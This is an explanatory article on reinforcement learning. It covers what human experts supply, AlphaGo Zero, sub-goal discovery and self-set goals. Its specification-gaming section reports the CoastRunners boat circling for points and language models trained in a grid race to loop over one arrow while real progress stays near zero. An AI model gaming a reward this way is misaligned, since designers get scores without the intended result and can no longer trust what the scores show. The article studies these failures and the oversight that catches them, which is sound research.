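# Reinforcement learning agents that find their own goals, and what becomes of human oversight

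## What the human expert supplies in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Researchers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots that assemble parts, and language models. In supervised learning, the more common method, a person labels each example with the correct answer. A reinforcement learning program gets only rewards, often long after the actions that earned them.

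People have given reinforcement learning programs a great deal of help. An expert, meaning here anyone whose knowledge of the task enters the training, may show the program how to do the task, write the rule that produces the scores, or break the task into stages. Newer methods need less of this help because the program finds its own intermediate goals and sometimes picks its own tasks. Whether such programs also need less human oversight, or only a different kind, is disputed, and the answer depends on what the expert had been contributing.

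### The learning loop

Suppose a robot has to collect a parcel from behind a locked door, and the key lies on a shelf on the robot's side. The shortest route takes 20 steps: 8 to pick up the key, 7 more to open the door and 5 to reach the parcel.

The agent is the program that controls the robot. At every step it receives the state, a description of the situation: where the robot is, whether the gripper holds the key, and whether the door is open. It then picks an action, such as moving forward or closing the gripper. The action changes the room, and the agent receives the new state and a reward, which is computed by a rule called the reward function. The simplest reward function for this task gives 1 when the robot reaches the parcel and 0 at every other step.

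What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that takes the shortest route has a return of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, at the start. A robot that needs 30 steps has a return of only 0.047, so discounting favours the quicker route even though the reward function has no term for speed.

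The policy is the learned rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The value function is its learned estimate of the return still to come from a given state. For a robot on the shortest route, the correct values are 0.135 at the start, 0.314 with the key in the gripper and 0.656 once the door is open. The reward function assigns no reward to getting the key, yet the value more than doubles by the time the robot has it. Training makes the actions that led to such rises more likely.

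All this assumes that the robot has reached the parcel at least once. If it chose at random among four actions at each step, and only one sequence of 20 actions led to the parcel, it would succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. The odds are better in a real room, where many routes lead to the parcel, but until the first success every attempt scores zero and the robot has nothing to learn from. Much of the expert's work is meant to get around this problem.

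### Five jobs for an expert

People did five jobs in HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on tasks such as fitting a memory card into a motherboard and assembling a shelf. People could help the parcel robot in the same ways.

An expert can demonstrate the task. With the parcel robot, the expert steers it by remote control to the key, through the door and up to the parcel, and stores the recordings. This gives the agent successes to learn from before it has produced any itself. Luo and colleagues recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations for a typical task and drew half of the data in each training step from the store that held them.

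Someone also has to write the reward, which includes deciding how a computer will detect success. A rule for the parcel robot might give a reward when the robot comes within half a metre of the parcel. Luo and colleagues trained a classifier, a small program that uses camera images to determine whether the task is complete. They typically trained it on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which took about five minutes to collect, and it generally classified more than 95% of test cases correctly. If it mistook failures for successes, or the reverse, they could collect more examples.

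The expert also names the sub-goals. For example, an expert who knows that the agent needs a key to open a door can train one policy for each stage or add a small reward for completing it. Luo and colleagues divided the motherboard assembly by hand into four subtasks, trained each separately and joined them with scripted movements.

The choice of training situations is easy to overlook. Somebody decides where the key may lie, whether the door is ever already open, and when an attempt ends. If the key always hangs on the same hook, the agent can succeed just by learning to go to the hook. Luo and colleagues varied the starting position of the robot's hand at random within an area they had marked out, and a script or a person reset the scene between attempts.

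Finally, an expert can judge the agent's attempts or stop them. A person might take control of the parcel robot when it is about to jam the key into the door frame. In HIL-SERL, operators could take over at any step with a three-dimensional mouse, and the agent learned from their corrections. The operators stepped in often at first and less as the policy improved. Luo and colleagues advise against frequent long takeovers that end in success, because they inflate the value function and make training unstable.

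Judging an attempt at a task takes different knowledge from demonstrating the task. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* points out that people who cannot play master-level chess or run a national power grid efficiently can still score an attempt at either. An agent may therefore become more skilled than its demonstrators while people can still judge its results, at least where they are easy to see.

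With this help, HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Policies trained only to imitate people, using the same amount of human data, averaged 49.7%. HIL-SERL's robots were also 1.8 times as fast as those running the imitation policies, so reinforcement learning added something the people had not shown.

These jobs can overlap. In *Res-HIL* (2026), another robot system, the moment at which a person takes over also feeds into the reward, so stopping the robot affects its score. The reward therefore depends partly on the operator's timing, and *GAINS* (2026), which deals with the same kind of training, describes real interventions as often late, inconsistent or noisy.

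### AlphaGo Zero: training without the demonstrator

The best-known case of taking one of these jobs away comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo began with human examples. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. They then let it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward during the game. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the imitative one. But the imitative network worked better inside the full program, which also looks ahead by simulating continuations. They guessed that this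 was because human players consider varied promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

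AlphaGo Zero starts with a network whose settings are random. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a value, v, which estimates who will win. Before each move the program simulates 1,600 continuations, guided by the network, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts yield a second set of probabilities, **π**, which usually favour much stronger moves than the network alone would choose. The program plays by them until the game ends and the rules give the result z, either +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

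$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from, replacing those a human demonstrator would provide.

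AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. Silver and colleagues report that after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, 89 games to 11.

The 100–0 score overstates the benefit of dropping the human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, two changes to the design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning roughly three games in four. The match against AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, because Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network but started from human games and kept some hand-written features. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's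 design on human games alone. This network predicted professional moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. In Go, at least, the program did not need human examples, and past a certain level they may have held it back.

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists a good deal that people still supplied. They gave the program the complete rules of Go, so it could determine the legal moves in every position, the exact position after each move and the winner at the end. It therefore had a perfect simulator and an error-free win signal. The designers also built in the shape of the board and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. They chose Tromp-Taylor scoring for training because the usual human systems are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders. The matches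 used Chinese rules.

Of the expert's five jobs, demonstration was gone, and nobody named sub-goals such as capturing stones. Self-play generated the training situations. New versions were also judged automatically, and a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games. All these substitutions relied on the rules of the game, which people had written down.

DeepMind's later programs needed less from human experts. AlphaZero, the subject of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), extended the method to two more games, again given only the rules. MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), planned without being told the rules. It learned a model that predicts the next internal state and the reward for an imagined action. Unlike an exact game engine,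 such a model can be biased, as the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions. MuZero didn't need a simulator for planning, but it still needed rewards from an outside source, such as a signal that it had won, to learn to predict them.

### Four things called a goal

The distinction between the intended goal and the reward function is hard to see in Go but matters almost everywhere else. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to achieve. For the parcel robot, that means getting the parcel undamaged and presumably leaving the door able to close. The reward function is the rule that scores training, for instance 1 point for coming within half a metre of the parcel, regardless of any damage.

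The learned goal is the outcome the trained agent steers towards, including in situations it never met in training. If the parcel was always in the far corner during training, the robot may have learned to go to the far corner instead of to the parcel, and its training scores would not reveal the difference. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. A sub-goal is an intermediate outcome, such as getting the key, on the way to something else. An expert can name sub-goals, or the agent can find them, for example by building reusable skills, called options, or by receiving a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

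In Go, the intended goal is to win and the reward function rewards winning, so the two are almost the same. They differ slightly because AlphaGo Zero trained under one scoring system and competed under another, but the difference was too small to worry about.

### Specification gaming and the boat race

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An agent that does this scores highly on the reward function in a way its designers did not want.

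The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

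The learning algorithm made no mistake here, as the parcel robot shows. Suppose an expert tries to help by giving the robot a reward of 0.1 each time it picks up the key. If the robot picks up the key and goes on to the parcel, its return, counted from the moment of the pick-up, is 0.1 + 0.9¹², or about 0.38. If it instead drops the key and picks it up again every two steps forever, its return is 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 0.53. A better algorithm will find this loop more reliably. A known remedy is to subtract reward when the robot loses progress as well as adding it when the robot makes progress, so that going round in circles earns nothing, but the expert has to think of doing this.

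Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice of training environment, like the reward, as part of the task specification, so an error in either can mislead the agent. They also note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Correct specification may therefore matter more as algorithms improve. When the specification is right, the same inventiveness is welcome. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal.

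The problem seen in video games in 2016 also occurs in recent language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into a miniature boat race on a grid. A visible reward counted arrow tiles crossed in the right direction, and a hidden score measured real progress round the course. They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, and the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At the two largest sizes, the visible reward rose to about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. The same models showed no such gap before training.

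Looping earned more reward than racing in CoastRunners, but not in the miniature, where a larger model with no training on the task completed laps and collected a visible reward of 24, slightly more than the loopers. The trained models found the loop early and never tried completing laps. So a reward can entrench the wrong behaviour even when it does not favour it, if the agent finds that behaviour first.

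OpenAI's suggested remedies for the boat include human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the course, and human evaluation of the agent's attempts, a very small amount of which might have been enough. Both would bring back the human expert that the game's score was supposed to replace.

### Does oversight disappear with the expert?

From here on, human oversight means people specifying what an agent should do, checking what it does, and correcting or stopping it. Some of the expert's five jobs belong to oversight more fully than others. Writing the reward specifies what the agent should do. Demonstrations and sub-goals do too, but they mostly convey how to do the task, and an agent that discovers a better way loses nothing by ignoring them. Judging and stopping the agent are how people check and correct it, and they can still work when the specification was wrong.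 According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about future systems of very broad ability, monitoring can limit the harm even from a model with the wrong goals.

Recent work on robots shows that it can be hard to tell whether the human operator's job has been eliminated. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the operator who supervises HIL-SERL. They studied when operators step in, for example when the arm hovers around one spot or drifts away from its target, and turned what they found into rules. When the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from a single demonstrated path, their system, AutoSERL, can steer it back to within 5 millimetres. On five of six tasks, AutoSERL reached a perfect success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL. Learning to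 hang up a spoon took 35 minutes instead of 70.

This helps because nobody has to sit beside the robot ready to take the controls. But people still labelled successes by hand, marked two recovery points on the path and set the distances. When Liu and colleagues tried other distances on one task, performance fell. The operator's knowledge of when to step in was now encoded in rules fixed before training. Liu and colleagues add that the recovery rule, which draws on one demonstration, would not work for tasks that can go wrong in many ways, and those are the tasks where an attentive person is most useful.

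On one reading of this history, human help is temporary, and agents will need less oversight as they learn to do without it. AlphaGo Zero is the strongest evidence for this view, but in Go the rules define the intended goal almost perfectly and a computer can check every result. On the opposing view, the work only shifts from the person controlling the agent to the person who writes the reward, builds the training situations or inspects the finished agent. Which view fits a given method depends on which of the expert's jobs it removes, what does that job instead, and whether anyone can still notice and correct a wrong goal.

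## Sub-goals an agent finds in order to earn a given reward

Naming sub-goals is one of the expert's five jobs, and researchers have been trying to hand it to the agent for more than twenty years. People still write the main reward. The agent looks for intermediate outcomes that make this reward easier to earn, as having the key makes it easier to reach the parcel. (Agents that get no task at all are a separate case.)

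### Why sub-goals help

If the parcel robot chooses at random among four actions at each step, it needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average to find one exact sequence of 20. If it can practise the first ten steps and the last ten separately, each half has 4¹⁰ sequences, or about 1.05 million, so the two halves together take about 2.1 million attempts, roughly 500,000 times fewer. Splitting the route at the key and the door, after 8 and 15 steps, reduces the total to about 83,000.

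The saving depends on three conditions. The robot needs a signal when it finishes a leg, or it cannot distinguish the one good sequence from a million bad ones. It also has to learn the first leg well enough to repeat it, because the second leg starts where the first one ends. Finally, the sub-goal has to lie on the way to the parcel. A spot ten steps away in the wrong direction also takes a million attempts to reach, and reaching it brings the robot no closer to the parcel.

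*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys hierarchical reinforcement learning, the field that studies such methods. It lists benefits that continue after an agent first succeeds. An agent that works in stages can more easily trace a failure to the stage that caused it, and it can reuse a skill such as opening doors in another task.

They also describe the drawbacks. An agent can always express the best possible policy in single actions, so sub-goals never raise the best achievable score, and they can lower it. They give the example of a robot whose fixed door-opening skill fails on a stuck door, which it would have to push and jiggle. Finding the sub-goals can also take more experience and computation than solving the task directly. This extra work is easier to justify if the agent can use the same skills in many later tasks.

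### Options and sub-goals defined

Klissarov and colleagues define an option, or reusable skill, as a triple, o = ⟨I, π, β⟩:

- I(s), the initiation function, is 1 if the option may start in state s and 0 if it may not.
- π(a | s), the option's policy, gives the probability of taking action a in state s while the option runs.
- β(s), the termination function, gives the probability that the option stops in state s.

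A higher-level policy chooses which option to run, and usually chooses again when that option stops. For the parcel robot, "get the key" could be an option that can start anywhere in the first room, moves the arm towards the shelf, and stops once the key is in the gripper.

Most methods for discovering options give each option a sub-goal, although an option does not need one. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) treats a sub-goal as a yes-or-no test on states. The test for "get the key" is whether the gripper holds the key, and many states pass it because the robot may be standing anywhere. When a state passes, the option stops and its policy receives an internal reward of 1, which does not count towards the main task. Once the agent has a test, it can train the option's policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, so discovering options becomes a problem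 of discovering useful tests.

Options also shorten planning. If the robot has learned that "get the key" takes 8 steps and brings no reward on the way, it can find the value of the starting position in one calculation, as 0.9⁸ times the value of having the key. This gives 0.43 × 0.314, or 0.135, the same answer as following all 20 steps.

### Earlier ways of finding sub-goals

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that successful runs have in common. As Klissarov and colleagues present the method, each state gets a score

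$$DD(s) = \prod_{\tau \in T^+} P(s \in \tau) \prod_{\tau \in T^-} \bigl(1 - P(s \in \tau)\bigr),$$

where T⁺ is the set of successful runs, T⁻ the set of failed ones, and P(s ∈ τ) the fraction of run τ that the agent spent in state s. Suppose the parcel robot has made two successful runs and two failed ones, each 20 steps long. If it passed through the doorway once in each success and never in a failure, the doorway scores 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. A spot near the shelf where it spent one step of each success but half of each failure scores about 0.0006. States above a chosen threshold become sub-goals.

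The method needs successful runs to compare, so it cannot help the agent succeed for the first time, which is the hard part for the parcel robot. A later version, also covered in the survey, looks for states that the agent visits repeatedly while solving a family of tasks.

Other researchers search for bottlenecks, small groups of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region. They draw the states as points and join two points when a single action leads from one to the other. A room then appears as a dense cluster, and a doorway as one of the few links between clusters. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) searches for such links in a map of only the agent's most recent experience.

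An agent can draw this kind of map before it has had any successes. The robot could even identify picking up the key as a sub-goal before it has opened the door. The state includes whether the gripper holds the key, so the first room appears on the map twice, once without the key and once with it, and picking up the key connects the two copies. But the map covers only states the agent has already visited, so it lacks the second copy until the robot has held the key.

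Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, choose as sub-goals the places where the agent's next move makes the most difference. They let the agent act at random and measure the entropy, or unpredictability, of the state that comes next. The entropy is 1 bit in a corridor where the agent is equally likely to go forwards or back, and 2 bits at a crossroads with four equally likely exits, so the crossroads is the better candidate. In camera images or continuous spaces, states rarely repeat exactly, so they also set distances that determine which states count as the same place and which lie one action away.

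A further group of methods looks for diverse skills. The agent tries to make its skills end in different places while keeping the result of each one predictable. Researchers express this as the mutual information between the skill G and the state S in which it ends:

$$I(G;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid G).$$

Four equally common skills that each lead reliably to a different corner score 2 bits. If every skill ends in a random corner, the score is 0, because knowing the skill reveals nothing about where the agent will end up. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) concentrates on the second term. A "manager" policy sets sub-goals for a "worker" policy and is penalised when the worker's end point is hard to predict. In the paper's example, the manager prefers a hallway junction to a narrow doorway that the worker might fail to get through. A bottleneck method would probably have picked the doorway, so these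 principles can lead to opposite choices.

### From a spike in novelty to a new option

In most of these methods, an agent that makes a sub-goal of a state it once visited usually tries to restore the whole state. Bagaria and colleagues object to this, using the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. After balancing for the first time, the child tries to recover the speed and the balance, but does not need the same weather or the same T-shirt. If the parcel robot first picked up the key while a chair stood by the window, an agent that matches whole states would need the chair back there before it counted the key as found. Their algorithm tries to identify the few features of the state that mattered.

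Bagaria and colleagues' method relies on a novelty reward, which is intrinsic, meaning that the agent computes it for itself. In a small world, the agent can count its visits to each state, N, and give itself a bonus of 1/√N. The bonus falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent has less incentive to return to familiar states. Counting does not work for images, which rarely repeat exactly, so the method uses a neural network that estimates the bonus and gives similar images similar scores.

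In each round, the agent first chooses one of its options and runs it. If the option reaches its sub-goal, the agent explores from there, using a policy that maximises the main reward plus 0.01 times the novelty bonus. If the highest novelty score along the way is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent uses the state with that score as the model for a new sub-goal.

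The agent compares this state with less novel ones from the same stretch of play. A vision program divides the image into candidate features, and the agent works out which account for the difference in novelty. In the simpler test domains, the agent replaces one feature at a time with its version from a less novel state. If the novelty falls by more than 0.1, it keeps the feature.

This replacement test can fail when features overlap in their effect. Suppose a room has both a new ladder and a new wall colour, and either alone is enough to raise the novelty from 0 to 0.8. Replacing just one of them changes nothing, so the agent would discard both. For complex images, Bagaria and colleagues instead approximate the Shapley value, a measure from the theory of cooperative games:

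$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{k!} \sum_{\rho} \bigl[v(B_i^{\rho} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i^{\rho})\bigr].$$

Here v is the novelty that a set of features produces, k is the number of features, and Bᵢ^ρ is the set of features that come before feature i in the order ρ. The formula adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages how much the novelty rises when feature i is added. The ladder adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4, and the wall colour has the same score. The agent keeps the features whose scores are more than one standard deviation above the average.

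From these features it builds the sub-goal test, a classifier g that gives 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$g(s) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ D\bigl(h(s_N), h(s)\bigr) < \xi, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The state s_N is the novel one, h crops an image to the chosen features, D measures how much the two crops differ, and ξ is the largest difference allowed. For the most complex test domain, the researchers set ξ so that the boxes around a feature in the two images must overlap by more than 30% of their combined area. Everything outside the boxes can change.

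The agent then uses the classifier as both the stopping rule and the internal reward for a new option. It trains the option's policy partly on runs that missed their target. If a run aimed at one sub-goal reaches another instead, the agent stores it as an example of how to reach the second.

To decide which option to run next, the agent gives each a utility:

$$U(o) = \alpha \hat{R}_o + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_{\text{int}}(s')\bigr].$$

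R̂ₒ is the average main reward that the agent has collected while running the option. The second term is the expected value of exploring from the states s′ in which the option succeeds, counting both main reward and novelty. The agent picks options with probability proportional to their utility. For example, with α = 0.25, an option with an average reward of 2 and an exploration value of 1 has a utility of 1.5. An option with an average reward of 0 and an exploration value of 0.5 has a utility of 0.5, so the agent picks it a third as often. The agent also avoids options that it is unlikely to complete from its current state.

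### Tests on three games

Bagaria and colleagues tested the algorithm in three domains where the agent sees only images and seldom receives a reward. In MiniGrid KeyCorridor, it has to move through rooms, pick up a key and unlock a door. In VisualTaxi, it drives around a 10-by-10 grid, collects a passenger and delivers them to one of eight destinations. In both, the agent earns a reward only when it completes the task. The third domain is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, keys and enemies that researchers have long used to test exploration.

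Their agent achieved a higher final score in all three domains than a standard agent, a novelty-seeking agent without options, and a version of their algorithm that matched whole images. The whole-image version beat the novelty-seeking agent in KeyCorridor but did worse in the other two.

These results leave open why matching whole images did badly. The agent looks for new sub-goals only after reaching an old one, so a version that often misses its sub-goals also finds fewer of them. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran another comparison in Montezuma's Revenge. They let a different agent explore for novelty, collected the novel states it found, and gave both versions the same fixed set of these states, from which each built its own tests. The version that attended to selected features finished with a return of about 1,100, and the whole-image version scored 0.

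This supports the paper's main claim that the test for whether a sub-goal has been reached matters as well as the choice of sub-goal. But the rival version was weak, because it used settings chosen for the other version and required the two images to match almost exactly at every pixel. A change in the displayed score or in an enemy's position could be enough to fail the test. We therefore can't tell from this result how much selecting features would gain over a looser comparison of whole images.

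The sub-goals varied in quality. One test in Montezuma's Revenge passed whenever the player stood in a certain part of the screen, in any room. Another passed when the player held the sword near two skulls, shortly before a reward. A third required the player to pick up a key with exactly one life left, which is a poor description of a useful skill. Some tests depended on moving enemies that the player cannot control. The number of options grew quickly at first and began to level off at around 200.

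### Sub-tasks that keep the original reward

In the algorithm of Bagaria and colleagues, the main reward affects which option the agent chooses but not how the option's policy behaves. That policy is trained only on an internal reward for passing the test, so it doesn't learn to avoid losing main reward on the way. If the quickest way to the key crossed an area where the robot lost a point with each step, the policy would learn to cross it.

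Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook and helped to introduce options, proposed a remedy with Machado and colleagues in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a reward-respecting sub-task, the agent collects the original rewards until it stops, then receives a stopping value. This value depends on the estimated value of the state it stops in and on a bonus for attaining some feature, such as being in a hallway.

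They describe each state by a list of features, xᵢ(s), and estimate its value as a weighted sum of them. The stopping value for the sub-task of attaining feature i is

$$z^i(s) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x}(s) + (\bar{w}^i - w_i)\,x_i(s).$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate of the state's value. In the second term, wᵢ is the current weight of feature i, and the bonus weight w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values that this weight takes as the estimates change. The option stops when the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. The agent thus prepares for occasions when the feature is worth a lot, while still counting the rewards it collects or loses on the way.

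Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal in the second room and loses 1 point for every step in a field between the start and the hallway. An option trained to take the shortest path to the hallway runs straight through the field, while the reward-respecting option goes around it. When the agent planned with the reward-respecting option, it found a good policy much faster than with single actions alone. Planning with the shortest-path option was slower than planning with no option, even though the hallway it led to is a bottleneck.

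The option's path depends on the size of the bonus. With a bonus weight of 1, the option avoids the field, but with a weight of 100 it takes the shortest path again because of discounting. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the bonus's value by about 1%, which is 0.01 when the weight is 1 and about 1 when the weight is 100. With the larger weight, a step of delay loses as much reward as a step in the field, so the detour is no longer worthwhile. A sub-task can therefore include the original reward in its definition and still produce an option that is largely unaffected by it.

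The method is part of a sequence that Sutton and colleagues call STOMP, for SubTask, Option, Model, Planning. The agent takes a sub-task, learns an option that solves it, learns a model of where the option leads and how much reward it earns, and plans with the model. In a larger test with four rooms and unreliable movements, planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options. Options from the option-critic method did worst, although it also trains on the main reward, so keeping the main reward was evidently not enough by itself to produce useful options. Sutton and colleagues found that option-critic had learned its options poorly in places it seldom visited.

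These experiments used small grid worlds, and the researchers chose the hallways as the features to attain. The agent learned how to reach the hallways and how to use the results, but it did not discover that hallways mattered.

### OaK: agents that pose their own sub-problems

Sutton's larger design, OaK ("options and knowledge"), would let the agent find the features as well. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises his talk on the design. OaK adds feature construction to the start of STOMP, so the agent creates a feature, sets itself the sub-task of attaining it, and then learns an option, a model and a plan as before. The parcel robot might notice that it can distinguish a closed gripper from an empty one, practise closing the gripper on things, and learn that doing so near the shelf makes the door easier to open. Sutton and colleagues suggest that a feature's usefulness in later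 stages should influence which features the agent constructs, so planning would eventually shape its choice of sub-problems.

According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, every part of the system would learn throughout the system's life, and each learned weight would have its own learning rate, which the system would adjust from experience. Sutton leaves so much to the agent because the world is so large. According to The Tech (2026), he argued in a lecture at MIT that designers can build in knowledge of a domain, but an agent also has to become more complex while it is running. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he adds that nobody can specify the right abstractions in advance because they depend on the world the agent is in.

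OaK is still a plan. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build it, and Sutton says in the interview that it will be implemented if all goes well. MuZero already learns a model and plans with it, so Sutton's claim that no system yet does this is too broad. Javed makes the narrower claim that no system yet does this with a model built on abstractions the agent has discovered for itself.

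The agent built by Bagaria and colleagues discovers its own sub-goals, but it picks options by their utility, without planning through a model of what the options do. Bagaria and colleagues name such planning as a possible next step. The agent in Sutton's experiments plans with models of its options, but people chose the features. OaK would require one agent to discover its own sub-goals and plan with models of its options, with all its parts learning at the same time.

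### What people still fix

People no longer have to write sub-goals such as "get the key" into these systems, but their decisions still influence which ones the agent finds and what it does with them.

| What people fix | Bagaria and colleagues | Sutton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | Points in the game, or a reward for completing the task | 1 point at the goal, minus 1 for each step in the field |
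| Weights | 0.01 for novelty; 0.25 or 0 for reward earned while running an option | Usually 1 for attaining the hallway |
| Thresholds | How large a spike must be, how relevant a feature must be, how closely a state must match | None for stopping, because the option compares two estimated values |
| Features | A contour detector or a pretrained image model finds them | One for each grid cell; researchers chose the hallways |

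The sub-goals still serve the main reward. If that reward favors the wrong behavior, good sub-goals only help the agent learn that behavior sooner. In the boat race, for instance, an option for getting to the lagoon would have helped the agent find the high-scoring loop faster.

The weights determine how much the main reward counts relative to the others. At a novelty weight of 0.01, a hundred completely new states are worth about as much as one point of main reward. But in KeyCorridor and VisualTaxi the agent gets no main reward until it has finished the whole task, so before its first success novelty alone guides it, however small the weight. Although people add the novelty reward to help the agent find the main one, this sub-goal can later displace the main goal.

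Bagaria and colleagues tried several values for two of the thresholds in Montezuma's Revenge. Most combinations scored above 1,000, so the algorithm does not depend on one exact setting. A lower threshold for counting a feature as relevant consistently worked better. The main task's score was the measure of success here too. In a domain without a reliable score, it would be harder to tell a good threshold from a bad one.

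The feature extractor limits what can become a sub-goal. Bagaria and colleagues used a simple contour detector for the two grid worlds, which have still backgrounds. Montezuma's Revenge was too complex for it, so they switched to Segment Anything, a pretrained image model that separates objects from their surroundings. They acknowledge that both tools favour objects. A parcel robot with such an extractor could easily make the key's position a sub-goal, but it would have trouble using something with no visible outline, such as how firmly it is gripping the key.

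## Goals an agent sets when it is given no task

The sub-goals described so far all served a reward that a person had written. Without that reward, the parcel robot has no reason to prefer one end of the room to the other, but it could still practise picking up the key, closing the door or pushing a chair to the window. If somebody later wanted a parcel fetched, the robot would already have learned most of the skills it needed.

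Researchers call an agent autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") if it generates its own goals and judges whether it has reached them. Such an agent could learn many skills without anyone listing the tasks in advance.

### Where the goals come from

Agents that look for sub-goals still take their purpose from an outside reward. Other agents pursue only the goals that a person gives them as input, such as "key in gripper".

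An autotelic agent often has the same kind of policy as an instruction follower, written π(a | s, g), where g is the goal. The autotelic agent gets g from a part of the system called the goal generator, rather than from an instruction. After training, a person can supply g instead and use the same policy to carry out requests.

The idea draws partly on psychology, which distinguishes extrinsic motivation, acting for a reward, from intrinsic motivation, acting because the activity is enjoyable. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces how researchers in the 2000s turned this distinction into algorithms. An intrinsic reward alone does not make an agent autotelic, because some intrinsic rewards, such as a novelty bonus, don't give the agent a goal at which it can succeed or fail.

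Sigaud and colleagues also distinguish autotelic learning from open-ended learning, two terms that papers often confuse. They define a process as open-ended if an observer would keep seeing it produce something new from time to time, without limit. A robot that chooses every day from the same ten goals is autotelic, but its learning is not open-ended.

### The training cycle

In each round of training, the generator picks a goal, the policy attempts it, a test scores the attempt, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. In many systems, the result also changes which goals the generator picks next. The test can be a yes-or-no check like the ones used for sub-goals. The algorithm can also use a failed attempt by storing it as an example of how to reach the state where it ended, much as the agent of Bagaria and colleagues does when it reaches the wrong sub-goal.

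In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) tested this cycle in three small worlds, hiding the built-in rewards from the agent. In Cliff Walking, a grid with a cliff along the route, the agent found the best route slightly sooner than an ordinary agent that could see the reward. In Frozen Lake, where the ice often sends the agent sideways, it took two to three times as long as the ordinary agent to reach a similar score. In the third world, a car must rock back and forth to climb one of two hills. The agent sometimes reached the top of the harder hill but did not retain the ability.

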